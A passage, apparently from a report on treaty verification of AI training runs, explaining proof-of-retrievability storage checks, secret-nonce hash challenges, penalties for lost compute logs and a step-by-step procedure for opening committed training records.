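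Random checks usually miss small losses, but an error-correcting code can make them harmless. The developer uses the code to enlarge the archive by about 11%, so that any 90% of the resulting blocks are enough to rebuild the original. If more than 10% are missing, checking 44 random blocks has a 99% chance of revealing the loss. Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced this combination of coding and checking in 2007 under the name *proof of retrievability*.

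A different test covers every byte. At the start, inside the trusted cluster, the verifier hashes the file once for each of 30 secret random numbers n, placing the number before the file:

answer = H(n || file)

The verifier keeps the 30 numbers and their answers, which take up less than two kilobytes, and reveals one number a year. The developer needs the whole file to compute each answer because the number, n, is hashed before the file. If n came after the file, a developer using SHA-256 could hash the file once, save the 32-byte intermediate result and the file's length, delete the file and still answer every challenge.

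The developer needs a reasonable deadline because retrieving files from a cheap archive can take up to two days. It can still destroy the file the day after a test. But if it passes every year and then reports that all its copies disappeared just before the opening, it will have trouble convincing anyone that old disks were the cause.

### What a failed opening should mean

The agreement has to say in advance what happens if the developer can't produce a committed item, and the consequence should depend on how easy the item was to keep. A compute log for a Llama-sized run fits on a memory stick, so the developer has little excuse for losing it. The verifier could count any missing hours toward the forbidden run, so that the developer would never gain by deleting an entry.

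This rule is severe. For 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilization, one lost month of logs would count as 1.0 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the example cap of 3 × 10^25. An honest developer could protect itself cheaply by keeping copies of the log in several places.

The agreement should be more lenient about a missing training state, because the files are large and the developer may be able to recreate one by replaying from an earlier state. If the recreated state matches the committed hash, it can replace the missing one. For missing training data, the agreement could accept deletions that an authority countersigned at the time and treat other losses as violations once they exceed a small, fixed share of the data. It should also require the developer to report losses promptly and let inspectors examine damaged equipment.

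### The order of checks at an opening

The two sides should settle what was committed before they argue about what it means. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer, the verifier and any witnesses compare their copies of the original root and its renewals. They confirm the dates, and that each renewal took place while the previous hash function was still secure.
2. The developer lists everything it cannot open. It has to do this before it knows the sample, or it could declare the incriminating items lost.
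3. The two sides generate a random number that neither controls, which selects the items and training intervals to examine. The verifier can add specific items if it has other evidence about them.
4. The developer brings the files and salts into the trusted cluster. The verifier recomputes every hash, under both functions if there are two, and checks each item's position in the tree.
5. The verifier checks that the logs have no gaps, that no chip appears in two jobs at once, and that the hours add up to the capacity of all the chips.
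6. The two sides replay the selected intervals on suitable old hardware or a tested imitation, search the data, and compare the compute log with power readings and other outside evidence.
7. They apply the treaty's rules, such as a compute cap or a ban on certain data, and release only the agreed verdict.

If an item fails at the fourth step, replaying it would test a file the developer never committed to, so the two sides should first deal with the failure under the agreed rules. After the verdict, they destroy the storage that held the opened files in the cluster. The rest of the record remains sealed under the same root, and the developer must keep protecting the remaining files and salts until it is no longer obliged to retain them.
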